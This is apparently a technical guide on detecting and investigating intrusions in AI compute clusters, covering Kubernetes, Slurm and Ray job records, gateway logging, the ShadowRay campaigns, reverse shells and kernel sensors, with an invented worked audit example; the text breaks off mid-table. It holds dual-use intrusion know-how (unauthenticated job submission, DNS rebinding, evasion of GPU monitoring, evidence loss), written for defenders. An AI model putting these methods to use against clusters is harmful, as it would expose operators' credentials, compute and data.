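# Detecting and Investigating Intrusions in AI Training and Serving Clusters

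## How an AI cluster runs work and what intruders want from it

An AI cluster is a group of machines that an organisation uses to train AI models or to run them in response to requests. Each machine is called a node, and most nodes have several GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Much of the design comes from scientific supercomputing, and NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute, lists large-scale AI training first among the uses of such systems. Intruders break into these clusters to mine cryptocurrency, to run models at someone else's expense, and to steal credentials, data or model weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model). To detect intruders, a defender first needs to know how ordinary work moves through a cluster and what traces it leaves.

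*NIST HPC Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) divides a high-performance cluster into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. Users log in and submit work through the access zone. The management zone holds the control plane, which is the set of services that accept, schedule and track work. The work runs in the computing zone, and its inputs and results are kept in the data storage zone. A training job touches all four zones, so an intruder who gets in by way of a training job can too.

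Many clusters use one or more of three open-source systems to run their work. Kubernetes starts containers across many machines and replaces them when they fail. Slurm gives users a set of nodes for a limited time and keeps everyone else in a queue. Ray spreads a Python program over many machines and can run inside Kubernetes.

A container is a process, or a small group of processes, with its own view of files and network settings, but it shares the operating system's kernel with everything else on the node. It starts from an image, a package that holds the program and its libraries. Nodes download images from a server called a registry. An image usually has a tag such as "latest", which its owner can move to a different image at any time. An investigator who wants to know exactly what ran therefore needs the image's digest, a cryptographic hash of its contents that always refers to the same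 image.

### A training job from submission to completion

To train a model on eight GPUs in a Kubernetes cluster, a researcher or an automated pipeline sends a job definition to the API server, the part of the control plane that receives every request. The definition specifies the command, the container image, the resources and the identity under which the job will run. That identity is normally a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person.

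According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server first tries its authentication methods one by one until one accepts the caller, and rejects the request if none does. It then checks whether the caller is authorised, based on the username, the action and the object concerned. If several authorisation modules are in place, approval from any one is enough. Admission control modules can then change or reject the request, and a single rejection stops it. If the request passes all these checks, the server writes the object's definition to etcd, the database that holds the cluster's state. Kubernetes can also keep an audit log that records each request's caller, time, action and target.

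Kubernetes has no user objects, so investigators have to use records from elsewhere to match a username in the audit log to a person. The stored job definition can differ from the one the caller sent, because an admission module may have filled in or changed fields. Admission modules do not act on requests that only read data, so rules enforced there will not stop an intruder with a stolen identity from reading whatever that identity's permissions allow.

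Once the definition is in the database, the control plane creates one or more pods. A pod is the unit that Kubernetes schedules, and it consists of one or more containers that run together on a single node. The scheduler picks a node with free GPUs, and the kubelet, an agent on that node, has the container runtime fetch the image and start the containers. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the pod is "Pending" while it waits for a node and while its image downloads, then "Running", and finally "Succeeded" or "Failed". The training processes read their data from shared storage, a file system or object store that many nodes can reach. They write logs as they run and periodically save a model checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the training state too, so that a crash does not lose weeks of work. When a container stops, Kubernetes keeps its exit code and its start and finish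 times, at least for as long as the pod's record exists.

Slurm reaches the same result with fewer parts. A central manager keeps the queue, and each node runs a small program, slurmd, that waits for work, executes it and reports back. The *Overview* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, compares slurmd to a remote shell, and it is useful to an intruder in the same way. A digital signature lets the node check that work is authorised to run there. Slurm can save its job history (which jobs users submitted, when, where they ran and how they ended) in an optional accounting database. At a site that never set up accounting, an investigator may find little about jobs that ended before anyone became suspicious.

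Ray requires less than either. According to Ray's documentation, a submission to its Jobs service consists of a command to run and a "runtime environment" that lists the files and packages the command needs. The job then runs until it completes or fails, even if the submitter disconnects immediately. Unless the submitter requests particular resources, the opening script runs on the head node, the machine that coordinates the rest, according to a 2024 copy of Ray's *Python SDK Overview*. A hostile job therefore starts, by default, on the same machine as the services that manage the cluster. Developers can also bypass the Jobs service by logging in to a node or using Ray's interactive client. The service's listing command shows work started in these ways, but the service cannot manage it.

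When Ray runs inside Kubernetes, the Kubernetes audit log records the creation of Ray's pods but not the jobs later sent straight to Ray, because those jobs never pass through the Kubernetes API server. The only change visible in Kubernetes is that some existing pods are busy.

### A request to a model that is already running

Serving a model leaves a different trail. An application usually sends its request to an AI gateway, a service that forwards requests to models and holds the keys needed to use them. *Life of a Request*, from the widely used open-source gateway LiteLLM, describes the steps. The application presents a virtual key, which the gateway issued and only the gateway accepts. The gateway looks up the key in a cache, or in its database if the cache has no entry, and checks the key's budget. It applies rate limits for the key, user, team and whole server. A router then chooses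 among the available copies of the model, tries another copy if one fails, and can fall back to a different model. If the model belongs to an outside company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the gateway sends the request to that company with the real provider key, which the application never sees.

If the model runs on the organisation's own GPUs, the request still has to reach a server inside the cluster. In a deployment that Intel documents, LiteLLM checks the virtual key, translates the model's name into an internal address and passes the request to a second gateway inside the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Introduction* to its inference extension, such a gateway selects a pool of inference servers (programs that hold a model in GPU memory and generate answers), checks how busy each one is or what it has cached, and forwards the request to the most suitable one.

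LiteLLM logs each request in a background task after it returns the answer. This keeps the service fast, but if the gateway crashes or an intruder kills it before the log is written, there may be no spending record for requests it has already served. In Intel's deployment, the gateway also answers repeated requests from a cache. Those requests never reach the inference server, so the gateway's logs and the server's logs will not match one for one even when nothing is wrong. The best way to trace a request across components is by the identifier LiteLLM attaches to each call, which its developers recommend for this purpose. Operators can turn off the logging of prompts and answers to protect privacy, which leaves an investigator with only the metadata, such as the cost of each request.

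### What intruders want, and which component exposes it

The simplest thing for intruders to steal is computing power, which any interface that accepts jobs exposes. Ray is the clearest example, because its dashboard, Jobs service and client give full control of the cluster. Its developers warn on Ray's *Security* page that anyone who can reach the relevant ports can execute code. Version 2.52.0 added token authentication, but the developers say that clusters still need network isolation. Some intruders use stolen computing power for mining, while others take access to the models themselves, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have faced six-figure cloud bills and that there is demand for model credentials in underground markets.

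Credentials are often worth more than the machine that holds them. Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins to AI systems, and in each the haul depended on what the component had within reach:

- A LiteLLM gateway held provider keys, its own master key and the address and password of its database. The intruders took these from the running process, used the database password to copy the gateway's tables of models and virtual keys, and prepared the host for mining.
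- RAGFlow, a system that lets models answer questions from an organisation's documents, stores each customer's model settings. The intruders altered the application so that it sent them every new provider key a customer entered. They installed no miner.
- Kestra runs automated workflows, and this installation could reach the Docker socket, the local interface that controls containers on a machine. Through it the intruders read settings, and potentially passwords, from neighbouring containers. They also mined.

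Microsoft advises treating a gateway as a top-tier store of secrets, and the first case supports this advice. Ordinary nodes hold credentials too. A pod may carry a token for its service account. On a rented machine, the cloud provider's instance metadata service, a local address that supplies settings and temporary credentials, can give cloud permissions to any process that can query it.

Training data and model weights sit mainly in shared storage, and an inference server also needs its own copy of the weights. Microsoft reported no theft of weights in its three cases, but we can't conclude much from that about how often it happens, because theft may be harder to notice than mining. A miner uses power for as long as it runs, which gives defenders plenty of chances to notice it. An intruder may need to copy a checkpoint only once, and the file read looks much like the one a training job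 makes whenever it restarts.

Finally, a cluster is a good base for attacking other systems because it has fast network links and often has trusted connections to the rest of the organisation. Cyberwarzone's *ShadowRay 2.0* reports Oligo Security's finding that intruders on hijacked Ray clusters had aimed a denial-of-service tool at production websites.

### Why these clusters are hard to watch

On an AI cluster, an unfamiliar program that downloads packages, opens connections to other machines and runs at full load for two days is probably somebody's experiment, though it would be alarming on an office laptop. Ray's developers say that Ray does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is software that hides files, processes or connections from the operating system's users; an S3 bucket is a store of files in Amazon's cloud.)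 Ray also does not enforce isolation between jobs that share a cluster. An intruder who can submit a job can therefore run code without breaking anything further, and the presence of unknown code is not by itself a reliable warning to defenders.

Heavy load is not a reliable warning sign either. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports that a simulated training load on one NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU, raised its power draw to 348.9 watts almost immediately. Within about two minutes, its temperature settled at 66°C, about 36 degrees above idle. The load was continuous matrix multiplication, which is steadier than real training with its pauses to load data and save checkpoints, but the result is enough to rule out a simple alarm on high power or heat, because legitimate training would set it off. Intruders can also falsify the readings.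 The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a campaign that entered through an exposed Ray job agent and tampered with the library that reports GPU activity.

Evidence can also disappear quickly. Kubernetes' *Jobs* explains that deleting a Job also deletes its pods, and *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* describes how an administrator can set finished Jobs to delete themselves after a fixed time. Kubernetes replaces a pod rather than moving it to another node. The replacement is nearly identical and may have the same name, but it has a different unique identifier, and any temporary volume tied to the old pod is deleted with that pod. An investigator who searches by name alone can therefore end up examining a clean replacement. In the cloud, software also adds nodes when the queue grows and deletes them when it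 empties, along with whatever was on their local disks.

NIST (2023) lists size, performance requirements, varied software and shared resources among the reasons that high-performance systems are difficult to secure. In large training runs, nodes commonly wait for one another at every step, so a monitoring agent that slows one node can slow hundreds. Owners therefore have a reason to keep such agents off the GPU nodes, but doing so leaves the most valuable machines with the least detailed records.

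### Signals and artifacts

Because so much vanishes, it helps to distinguish signals from artifacts, though people often call both "evidence". A signal is a reason to look, such as an alert about a strange connection or a GPU that is busy when no job should be using it. An artifact is something investigators can examine later, such as a saved job definition, an image with a known digest or a copy of a process's memory. In *Investigating Security Incidents with Forensic Snapshots in Kubernetes*, Goldoni and Stoyanov make much the same distinction between detecting whether something bad happened and investigating what happened, how, why and by whom. They argue that traditional forensics suits Kubernetes badly because it assumes fixed hosts and lasting disks, and so misses what exists only in memory.

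Their demonstration of an attack on a Python application shows how quickly an attack can progress. They saved the state of the running container at short intervals. In the first copy, a shell started by the application is looking up a web address. In the second, the lookup has finished and a new shell has replaced the first. In the third, the new shell is listing the container's files. An alert might have fired at any of these moments, but only the saved copies preserve the order of events and show which process started which.

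The same record can be both a signal for detection and an artifact for investigation. Goldoni and Stoyanov list audit logs as a source for both. An audit entry that triggers an alert is a signal when it arrives, but it becomes an artifact only if somebody stores it where neither the intruder nor the cluster's routine cleanup can delete it.

Records of either kind come from five layers, and no single layer covers a whole intrusion. A cryptocurrency miner submitted as a job might appear in all five, but if an intruder copies a provider key from a gateway and uses it from abroad, the theft and use might appear only in the gateway's logs and the provider's bill.

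| Layer | Typical records | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Audit log, job definitions, job history, gateway request logs | Who asked for what, under which identity, and where it ran |
| Host | Process starts and their parents, file changes, logins | What the job did once it reached the node |
| Network | Connections, name lookups, traffic volumes | Which systems the node contacted and how much data left |
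| Accelerator | GPU power, temperature, memory use, active processes | When the chips were busy, and with which process |
| Cloud account | Cloud audit log, use of credentials, billing | Whether someone used stolen credentials, created machines or ran up charges |

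## Unexpected jobs and the audit of job history

An intruder who submits a job leaves an entry in the job history. That entry is often the earliest record of the intrusion, and an investigator can read it without logging in to a machine the intruder may still control. However, Ray, Kubernetes, Slurm and the cloud providers' training services record different details about a job, and some lose the record within minutes or when the cluster restarts.

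### What Ray records

A Ray job record begins with the entrypoint, the command the submitter asked Ray to run. The other fields in Ray's *JobDetails* include the runtime environment, status, start and end times, exit code, any error message and the ID of the node where the command ran. Another field shows whether the job came through the Jobs service or is what Ray calls a "driver" job, which a program starts by connecting to the cluster directly.

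No field holds the submitter's name or network address. The submitter fills in the metadata field, so it doesn't reliably identify them. To find out who sent a job, an investigator needs records from a system in front of Ray, such as a proxy that requires users to log in, or the network's connection logs.

The resource figures in Ray's *JobInfo* can also understate what a job uses. They give the CPUs, GPUs and memory requested for the entrypoint, but the program that the entrypoint starts can request more from Ray. A job whose record shows no GPUs may therefore be using every GPU in the cluster.

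The runtime environment can contain passwords, because developers often pass them to programs as environment variables. Ray hides these values when the dashboard sends a record to a browser, but its command-line and Python tools receive them in full. An intruder who can list jobs with those tools can therefore collect secrets, and an investigator who exports the list should store it as carefully as a password file.

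The job's output is in a separate log file named after its submission ID. According to a 2024 copy of Ray's *Configuring Logging*, this file is in a temporary directory on the node, which machines usually clear when they reboot. Ray also rotates some of its service logs at 512 MB and keeps five old copies, so a busy cluster loses the oldest entries in those logs. Ray's *Log Persistence* lets operators choose a tool to send the files elsewhere. If a cluster sends its logs to Google's logging service, an investigator can search for a job's output by submission ID, according to Google Cloud's *Collect and view logs and metrics for Ray clusters*.

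The job list can also be lost when the head node restarts. Ray's *GCS Fault Tolerance* explains that the service holding the cluster's metadata keeps it in memory by default, and that the metadata survives a restart only if the operator has connected a Redis database or enabled a newer on-disk store, which is still in alpha. In *How to persist logs directory after head node restart*, a user on Ray's forum reported that after the head node's pod was replaced, the dashboard looked as if nobody had ever submitted a job. An intruder who crashes the head node, or an administrator who restarts it to fix a slow cluster, can erase the list in the same way.

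Ray on Kubernetes now has a partial remedy for the loss of job records when a Ray cluster is deleted. *Introducing KubeRay v1.6 and v1.7* (2026), from Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, announced a beta History Server that keeps logs and events after the deletion. A collector runs beside Ray in each pod and uploads these records to cloud storage. Operators have to set this up themselves. The example in Google Cloud's *Debug completed Ray jobs with Ray History Server* deletes the job object 90 seconds after the job finishes, so that the collector has time to upload the remaining records.

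That example gives the whole pod one identity, with a role that can overwrite and delete files in the storage bucket. A hostile job runs in the same pod as the collector, so it could delete the history the collector has just saved. Google wrote the example for debugging, where this hardly matters. If the history is to serve as evidence, the bucket needs a retention rule that the pod's identity cannot change.

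### What Kubernetes, Slurm and a managed service record

Kubernetes can record much more in its audit log, but a self-managed cluster writes no such log until the operator supplies a policy. For each kind of request, the policy sets one of four levels:

- None: the server records nothing.
- Metadata: it records the caller, time, action and target.
- Request: it also records what the caller sent.
- RequestResponse: it also records the object the server returned.

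A job's command and image are in the body of the request that creates it. Audit logs at the Metadata level leave out the body, so an investigator can learn that a service account created a Job at 02:14 but not what the Job ran. The fullest level, RequestResponse, is the most useful for job creation because it also records the returned object, which includes any changes that admission modules made. Operators should not use this level for every resource, since the log would then contain the cluster's stored passwords.

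When a person creates a Job in Kubernetes, the control plane creates the pods under its own service account, so searching the audit log for pods created by that person finds nothing. The investigator has to follow the pod's owner reference, a field that points back to the Job. An intruder may not need a new job, because an exec request can start a command inside a container that is already running. If the audit log covers exec requests, it records the caller, the pod and the first command. If that command was a shell, the log doesn't record what the caller typed afterwards.

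The job definition might identify an image only by its tag. Kubernetes records the image's digest in the pod's status when the container starts, but that record disappears with the pod.

Slurm keeps better records of who ran each job. If a site has set up the accounting database, each entry shows the user, account, nodes, resources, times, exit code and usually the command line that submitted the job. The database stores the batch script and the job's environment only if the administrator turns on the option for each. Even then, it does not store the programs that the script calls, and it normally holds no image digest. Slurm's history command lists only jobs since midnight by default, so an auditor needs to give it a start date to see older ones.

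On a managed training service, a cloud provider runs the customer's training job, and the customer never handles the machines. In Amazon SageMaker, for example, the job's description includes the container image, settings, data locations, machine types, times and the role the job runs under. It does not identify the person who requested the job. CloudTrail, the Amazon account's audit log, records the caller and the caller's network address. CloudTrail does not log reads of individual files in storage unless the customer pays for that, so a hostile job may read training data without leaving a trace there. The customer usually has no record of the processes that ran on the machine either.

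| Record | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|
| Ray job list | Until the head node's metadata service stops |
| Ray log files | Until the machine clears its temporary directory, often at reboot |
| Kubernetes events (short notices about scheduling, image downloads and failures) | One hour |
| Kubernetes Job and pod objects | Until a person or a cleanup rule deletes them |
| Kubernetes audit log | As long as the operator's rotation settings or log store allow |
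| Slurm controller's own memory of a finished job | About five minutes |
| Slurm accounting database | Indefinitely, unless the administrator sets a purge period |
| CloudTrail's built-in event history | 90 days |

### The ShadowRay campaigns

The best public evidence of what a job history can reveal comes from two campaigns against Ray. Researchers at the security company Oligo disclosed the first on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. The intruders exploited a weakness, CVE-2023-48022, that let them submit jobs to Ray without a password.

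MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, dates the activity from September 2023 to March 2024, with victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among other sectors. The intruders opened reverse shells (command sessions that a compromised machine opens to the attacker), copied password hashes and mined cryptocurrency on GPUs. Oligo Security found that the intruders had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Any of those clusters that restarted in that time with Ray's default settings would have lost its record of the first hostile job.

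In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo reported a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, by a different group that called itself IronErn440. They think it may have begun in September 2024. The group used much the same method, and their report describes the jobs in far more detail.

The first job was a probe that sent a web request to an address the attackers had set up on a public callback service. If the request arrived, they knew that the server had run their command, without having to study each server's replies. The probe was easy to recognise in the job history because it did nothing except contact one unfamiliar address. The attackers then ran small jobs to check which user the jobs were running as, how many CPUs the machine had and whether it held Amazon credentials.

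When some of these jobs failed, Ray's dashboard showed the attackers the same permission errors it would show a developer. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers used these errors to change their code and succeeded on the next attempt. A job that succeeds after a few nearly identical ones have failed is therefore worth an alert. Anyone who can read job output can use it to improve an attack, so access controls should cover reading the job history as well as submitting jobs.

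The attackers spread by having Ray list every live node and pinning a copy of their program to each one. They used Ray's ordinary scheduling feature and didn't need to exploit another flaw. Oligo's report calls these copies jobs, but its code shows they were tasks, the smaller units of work that a single Ray program distributes. In an audit, one entry in the job list, with one node ID, can therefore represent hostile code on every machine in the cluster.

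Another program counted the cluster's CPUs and GPUs and submitted a job requesting exactly 60% of the total, which would be 600 CPUs on a cluster with 1,000. Lumelsky and Elbaz read this as an attempt to avoid notice by leaving the owner some capacity, which seems right. But the 60% target did not limit load. Lumelsky and Elbaz also describe compromised clusters at 99% CPU use, and a large one where 60% of the cluster was running at full capacity, so the amount a job requests is a better clue than the load.

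The commands that opened reverse shells, one of which stayed open for 22 hours, were visible in the job history, but much of what the attackers did next was not. They installed a scheduled task that downloaded and ran their latest script every 15 minutes. New instructions could then reach the machines without passing through Ray, and kept arriving even if the original job was deleted. The attackers also added their own login keys. GitLab, which hosted the scripts, removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they had resumed on GitHub, and when GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours.

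Besides taking computing power, the attackers copied database passwords from the environment variables of Ray jobs. The same values appear in job records. One victim's cluster could reach a shared drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. A later summary by the cloud security company Wiz goes beyond this evidence by listing proprietary models among the things the attackers copied out. Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that the attackers could have stolen them. Ray's job history does not record which files a job read, so an investigator needs storage and network logs to find out whether the models were taken.

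The report's most quoted number is its count of exposed servers, which is over 200,000 in most of the report and over 230,000 in one place. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine for machines that answer on the internet, and is not a count of victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and they say only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised. The report is also inconsistent about growth. A chart caption describes a tenfold rise, which would mean about 20,000 servers at the start, but the earlier number in the text is a few thousand. Oligo also sells a product that detects this kind of attack. These problems don't cast doubt on the individual compromises, which the report documents with screenshots and logs, but nobody has published a reliable count of them.

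### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

The entry for CVE-2023-48022 is labeled "disputed" because Ray's developers do not accept that it describes a bug. They write on Ray's security page that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Operators should put Ray on a controlled network, place a login proxy in front of it, and use separate clusters for work that must be kept apart.

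Lumelsky and Elbaz agree that the design is safe on a trusted network, but they complain that many people expose Ray to the internet anyway and that, because the flaw is disputed, there was never a fixed version. Organisations that manage risk by installing updates therefore had nothing to install. The OECD's AI incident database entry *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) counts the first campaign as a real incident despite the vendor's objection, because researchers had confirmed both the attacks and the harm.

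The developers have the stronger argument about isolation, because no login check will stop an authorised user from running harmful code on a system built to run any code. The critics were right about authentication, and Anyscale largely conceded this. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) called authentication a missing layer and wrote that relying on the network alone was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments".

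Ray 2.52 added token authentication in November 2025. When it is on, clients must send a token, a long shared password, with every request. It was off by default at first. According to Ray's documentation from November 2026, version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters that a program starts on its own machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. In 2.59, an operator who starts a head node by hand without having created a token still gets a cluster without authentication, and Ray logs a warning. In 2.61, the head node won't start without a token unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication, in which case Ray logs a warning. An investigator should check the version, the authentication setting and the logs for either warning before assuming that whoever submitted a job needed a token.

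The token also cannot identify who submitted a job, because everyone on the cluster shares it. It does not expire, and by default Ray stores it as plain text in a file. An intruder whose job can read that file can use the token to get back in until the operator restarts the cluster with a new one.

On Kubernetes, a better option is to use Ray 2.55 or later, which Anyscale says lets callers use their own Kubernetes service accounts and checks with Kubernetes whether each caller has permission to use that cluster. The job record still has no field for the submitter, but the Kubernetes audit log may show the permission check, with a name and a time.

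### A second way in, through the browser

A later flaw weakened the argument that a private network is protection enough. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the security advisory for CVE-2025-62593, describes how a malicious web page or advertisement could submit a job to Ray through a developer's browser. The page uses DNS rebinding, in which the attacker points the page's domain name to an address on the developer's machine or internal network so that the browser lets the page talk to Ray. Ray had tried to block browsers by rejecting any request that identified itself with a name beginning "Mozilla", but Firefox and Safari let a page change that name. The flaw affects every version before 2.52.0, and the advisory rates its severity 9.4 out of 10.

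This route is awkward to investigate because it looks local. The job appears in the history like any other, and the network logs show a connection from an employee's laptop, or none at all if Ray was running on the laptop itself. The employee may truthfully say that they submitted nothing. The browser history and DNS lookup records are then more useful than any of Ray's own records.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Taiwan's computer emergency team, TWCERT/CC, also lists the flaw among that week's additions in its *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報*. CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of attacks, but its catalogue entries do not include the victims' names or number.

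Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* reports first-hand data from honeypots run by the security company Bitsight. A criminal network called RondoDox tried to exploit the flaw on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE entry was published, apparently because demonstration code was already public. The attempts could not have worked because the requests identified themselves with a name beginning "Mozilla", which Ray was checking for.

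That mistake also shows how easily the two flaws are confused. An attacker who can reach an exposed Ray server directly can use CVE-2023-48022 to submit a job without the browser trick. Both attacks reach the same Jobs service and leave the same kind of record, but the fixes are different. Installing Ray 2.52.0 closes the browser route but leaves authentication off, so an organisation could meet CISA's deadline and still run an open cluster.

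### Auditing the job list

The job history showed the ShadowRay attackers' probes and shell commands. But few people read through a list of thousands of jobs, and an unfamiliar command alone proves little on a research cluster. It is more reliable to compare the job list with what the organisation approved, and then compare what is running on the machines with the list.

1. **List every job in the period, from every system.** Include finished and failed jobs, Ray's driver jobs, Kubernetes pods that no Job created, and every region the organisation's cloud account can use. Copy the records before doing anything else, because the clock is already running on many of them.
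2. **Match each job to an approved identity, a code commit, an image digest and a resource request.** The other side of each match has to come from somewhere the submitter could not write to, such as the build system, the code repository, the image registry or the list of GPU reservations. For Ray, also compare the runtime environment with the approved one, because packages that a job downloads at the start do not change the image's digest.
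3. **Flag every job that lacks a match, and look at the flagged jobs in order of time.** Several odd jobs close together are often a single story. Most flags will turn out to be somebody's shortcut.
4. **Check every node for work that has no job behind it.** List the processes and containers that are running and the GPUs that are busy, and find the job that accounts for each. What is left over may be a process that outlived its job, a program someone started after logging in directly, or a scheduled task like ShadowRay's.

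A job that matches fully can still be malicious, because an intruder with a stolen identity can submit an approved program with an approved image and change only where the output goes. The audit is good at finding jobs that bypassed the normal submission process, as those in both ShadowRay campaigns did.

As an illustration, take an invented cluster of five nodes with eight GPUs each. Nodes 1 to 3 run Kubernetes Jobs. Nodes 4 and 5 run Ray in pods that stay up permanently. Approved work goes through a submission service, which keeps its own list of who asked for what. At 02:00 an auditor sees these jobs, all of them invented too:

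| Job | System | Start | Command | GPUs requested | On the approved list? | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kubernetes | 18:02 | Train a model | 16 | Yes | Running |
| B | Kubernetes | 21:40 | Evaluate a model | 2 | Yes, but with a different image digest | Running |
| C | Ray | 23:15 | Contact an unfamiliar web address | 0 | No | Succeeded after 1 second |
| D | Ray | 23:31 | Python with a long encoded string | 0 | No | Failed: permission denied |
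| E | Ray | 23:38 | As D, slightly changed | 0 | No | Succeeded after 40 seconds |
| F | Ray (driver) | 00:10 | Notebook session | Not recorded | No | Running |

Job A matches on every point. The registry's log shows that the build system pushed a new image under job B's old tag at 21:10, from a commit that a colleague had reviewed, so the auditor clears job B. Job F belongs to a researcher who connected to Ray directly instead of using the submission service. She confirms this, and the login records match her account. The remaining jobs, C, D and E, look much more like a probe, a failed attempt and a corrected attempt than like three separate experiments.

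The auditor then checks the nodes and finds 27 busy GPUs. Jobs A and B are using 18 of them, and the notebook is using one on node 4. The other eight are on node 5, where no job is running. Kubernetes shows nothing wrong because Ray's pod holds those eight GPUs whether or not it uses them. But the processes on node 5 started at 23:38, during job E.

The history lists job E as finished because its command ended, but the programs it had started kept running. Lumelsky and Elbaz list a shell command that detaches programs in this way among the signs of ShadowRay 2.0. An auditor who had looked only at running jobs would have seen A, B and F, and might have stopped there. An auditor who trusted only the GPU readings could also go wrong, since Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use on some machines where ShadowRay's miners were running. To learn what job E's remaining processes are doing and what they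 are connecting to, the auditor has to examine node 5 itself.

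## Reverse shells, tunnels and miners on the host and network

The eight busy GPUs on node 5 of the invented cluster are still running programs started by a job that has ended. The auditor can get the programs' names from a list of running processes, but an intruder can choose those names. The intruder would find it much harder to control what the operating system records when a program starts, opens a connection or changes a file. Those records can show whether node 5 is mining, giving someone a remote shell or relaying traffic into the rest of the network.

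### What a reverse shell looks like to the operating system

Firewalls usually block connections from the internet to a compute node but let the node connect outward, because jobs need packages and data. A reverse shell exploits this by having a process on the node connect to the intruder's machine. The intruder then types commands into that connection as if logged in to the node.

A Linux process normally starts with three numbered channels: 0 for input, 1 for ordinary output and 2 for errors. In a normal login, they connect to a terminal. In the simplest reverse shell, a process opens a network connection, redirects all three channels to it and starts an interpreter such as bash or Python. The interpreter inherits the channels, so it takes commands from the network and sends the results back over the same connection. Each step requires a system call (a request from a program to the kernel),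 so a sensor that records connections, redirected channels and program starts can capture the whole sequence.

If the shell is still running, an investigator can also find it in /proc, the directory where Linux lists each process's open files and network connections. A shell that takes its input directly from an outside network connection is strong evidence of an intrusion, because people hardly ever start one that way. But some intruders want a proper terminal, so they use a relay process that holds the connection and passes text to the shell through a pseudo-terminal, which is a terminal imitated in software. That shell looks like any login shell, and the suspicious connection is listed under its parent process, the relay.

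AI work routinely produces the relay pattern. A terminal in a Jupyter notebook is a shell on a pseudo-terminal behind a web server. A remote debugger may connect from a training process to a developer's laptop and run whatever the developer types. The direction and address of the connection help distinguish these uses from an attack. A notebook's connection normally comes in through the organisation's login proxy, and a debugger's normally goes to an internal address, while ShadowRay's shells connected out to the attackers' machines.

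### Sensors in the kernel

Most current sensors collect these events with eBPF, which *FedMon* (2025) describes as a virtual machine inside the Linux kernel. Administrators use it to attach small programs to kernel functions or to tracepoints, which are places that kernel developers have marked for observation. When a process makes a system call, the attached program runs and passes the details to a monitoring agent. Because ordinary containers share the node's kernel, one sensor covers all of them, including those whose owners installed no monitoring.

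Falco and Tetragon are two widely used open-source sensors of this kind. Falco checks events against a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) lists unexpected shells, network connections and file writes among the events Falco's rules cover. Tetragon can also kill processes. In that paper's example, it kills one that tries to open a service account token inside a sandbox that should have none.

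Automatic killing suits a gateway or an inference server, where a replacement can start within minutes. It is riskier on a large training run, where a false alarm on one node can stop the whole job, so an alert that a person checks is usually the better choice.

*The National Research Platform* (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025) describes how miners got into the platform, a shared research cluster with more than 1,400 GPUs, through unsecured services that users ran themselves, such as JupyterHub. The operators had relied on alerts about overloaded nodes, but legitimate work often caused the overload. They chose Falco because it records each process's command, arguments and ancestry, along with the container's image and pod. The paper does not report how many miners Falco caught or missed, so it is stronger evidence for collecting this data than for Falco's performance.

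Measured performance depends heavily on what counts as a detection. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) applies rules from Falco's default set of about 100 to recorded system calls. One of its scorings follows Falco's usual practice and counts a session as malicious if any rule fires. On a research cluster, that standard would flag many benign notebooks. The test also leaves out rules about kernel modules because the recordings do not contain those events, so its results do not cover one of the more useful signs of a miner.

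The slowdown a sensor causes matters more on a training cluster than on most systems. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) reports that its sensor blocked reverse shells and slowed typical containerised workloads by less than 2.5%. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, a 2.5% slowdown would waste the equivalent of 25 GPUs. Training may slow down less, because most of its arithmetic runs on the GPUs without system calls. But a job that opens millions of small files makes many system calls, and the sensor loses events if they arrive faster than it can read them. Operators should measure both the slowdown and the lost events on their own jobs.

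### Why lineage matters more than a name

In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the intruders named their program "python3", which attracts little attention on an AI cluster, and started it with arguments that resembled those of a Linux service. Its process lineage, the chain of parent processes that started it, was much more revealing. The LiteLLM gateway had started a Python command, which downloaded the file to a temporary directory and ran it.

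How suspicious a shell is depends on its parent process. An inference server starts its workers when it loads a model and may then answer requests for weeks without starting another process, so a shell under it is worth investigating immediately. A notebook server starts a shell whenever a user asks for one. A rule that treats both alike will either miss shells under inference servers or produce too many alerts about notebook servers.

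Training workers are harder to judge. The training library PyTorch can call a compiler to build faster code, and package installers run shells and download files from unfamiliar addresses. Distributed launchers start one process per GPU, and some do this by logging in to every node over SSH. Most of this activity happens while a job is starting, so a shell that appears under a training worker six hours into a run is more suspicious than one in the first minute, although a crash and restart can also produce a late shell.

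The sensor has to record lineage at the time. When a parent process exits, Linux gives its surviving children a new parent, usually process 1, the first process in the container or on the machine. That has already happened on node 5. The process list shows a program called python3 with process 1 as its parent, which reveals nothing about job E. Stored sensor events, also invented here, fill the gap:

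| Time | Event | Parent at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 23:38:02 | A shell starts | Ray's job runner |
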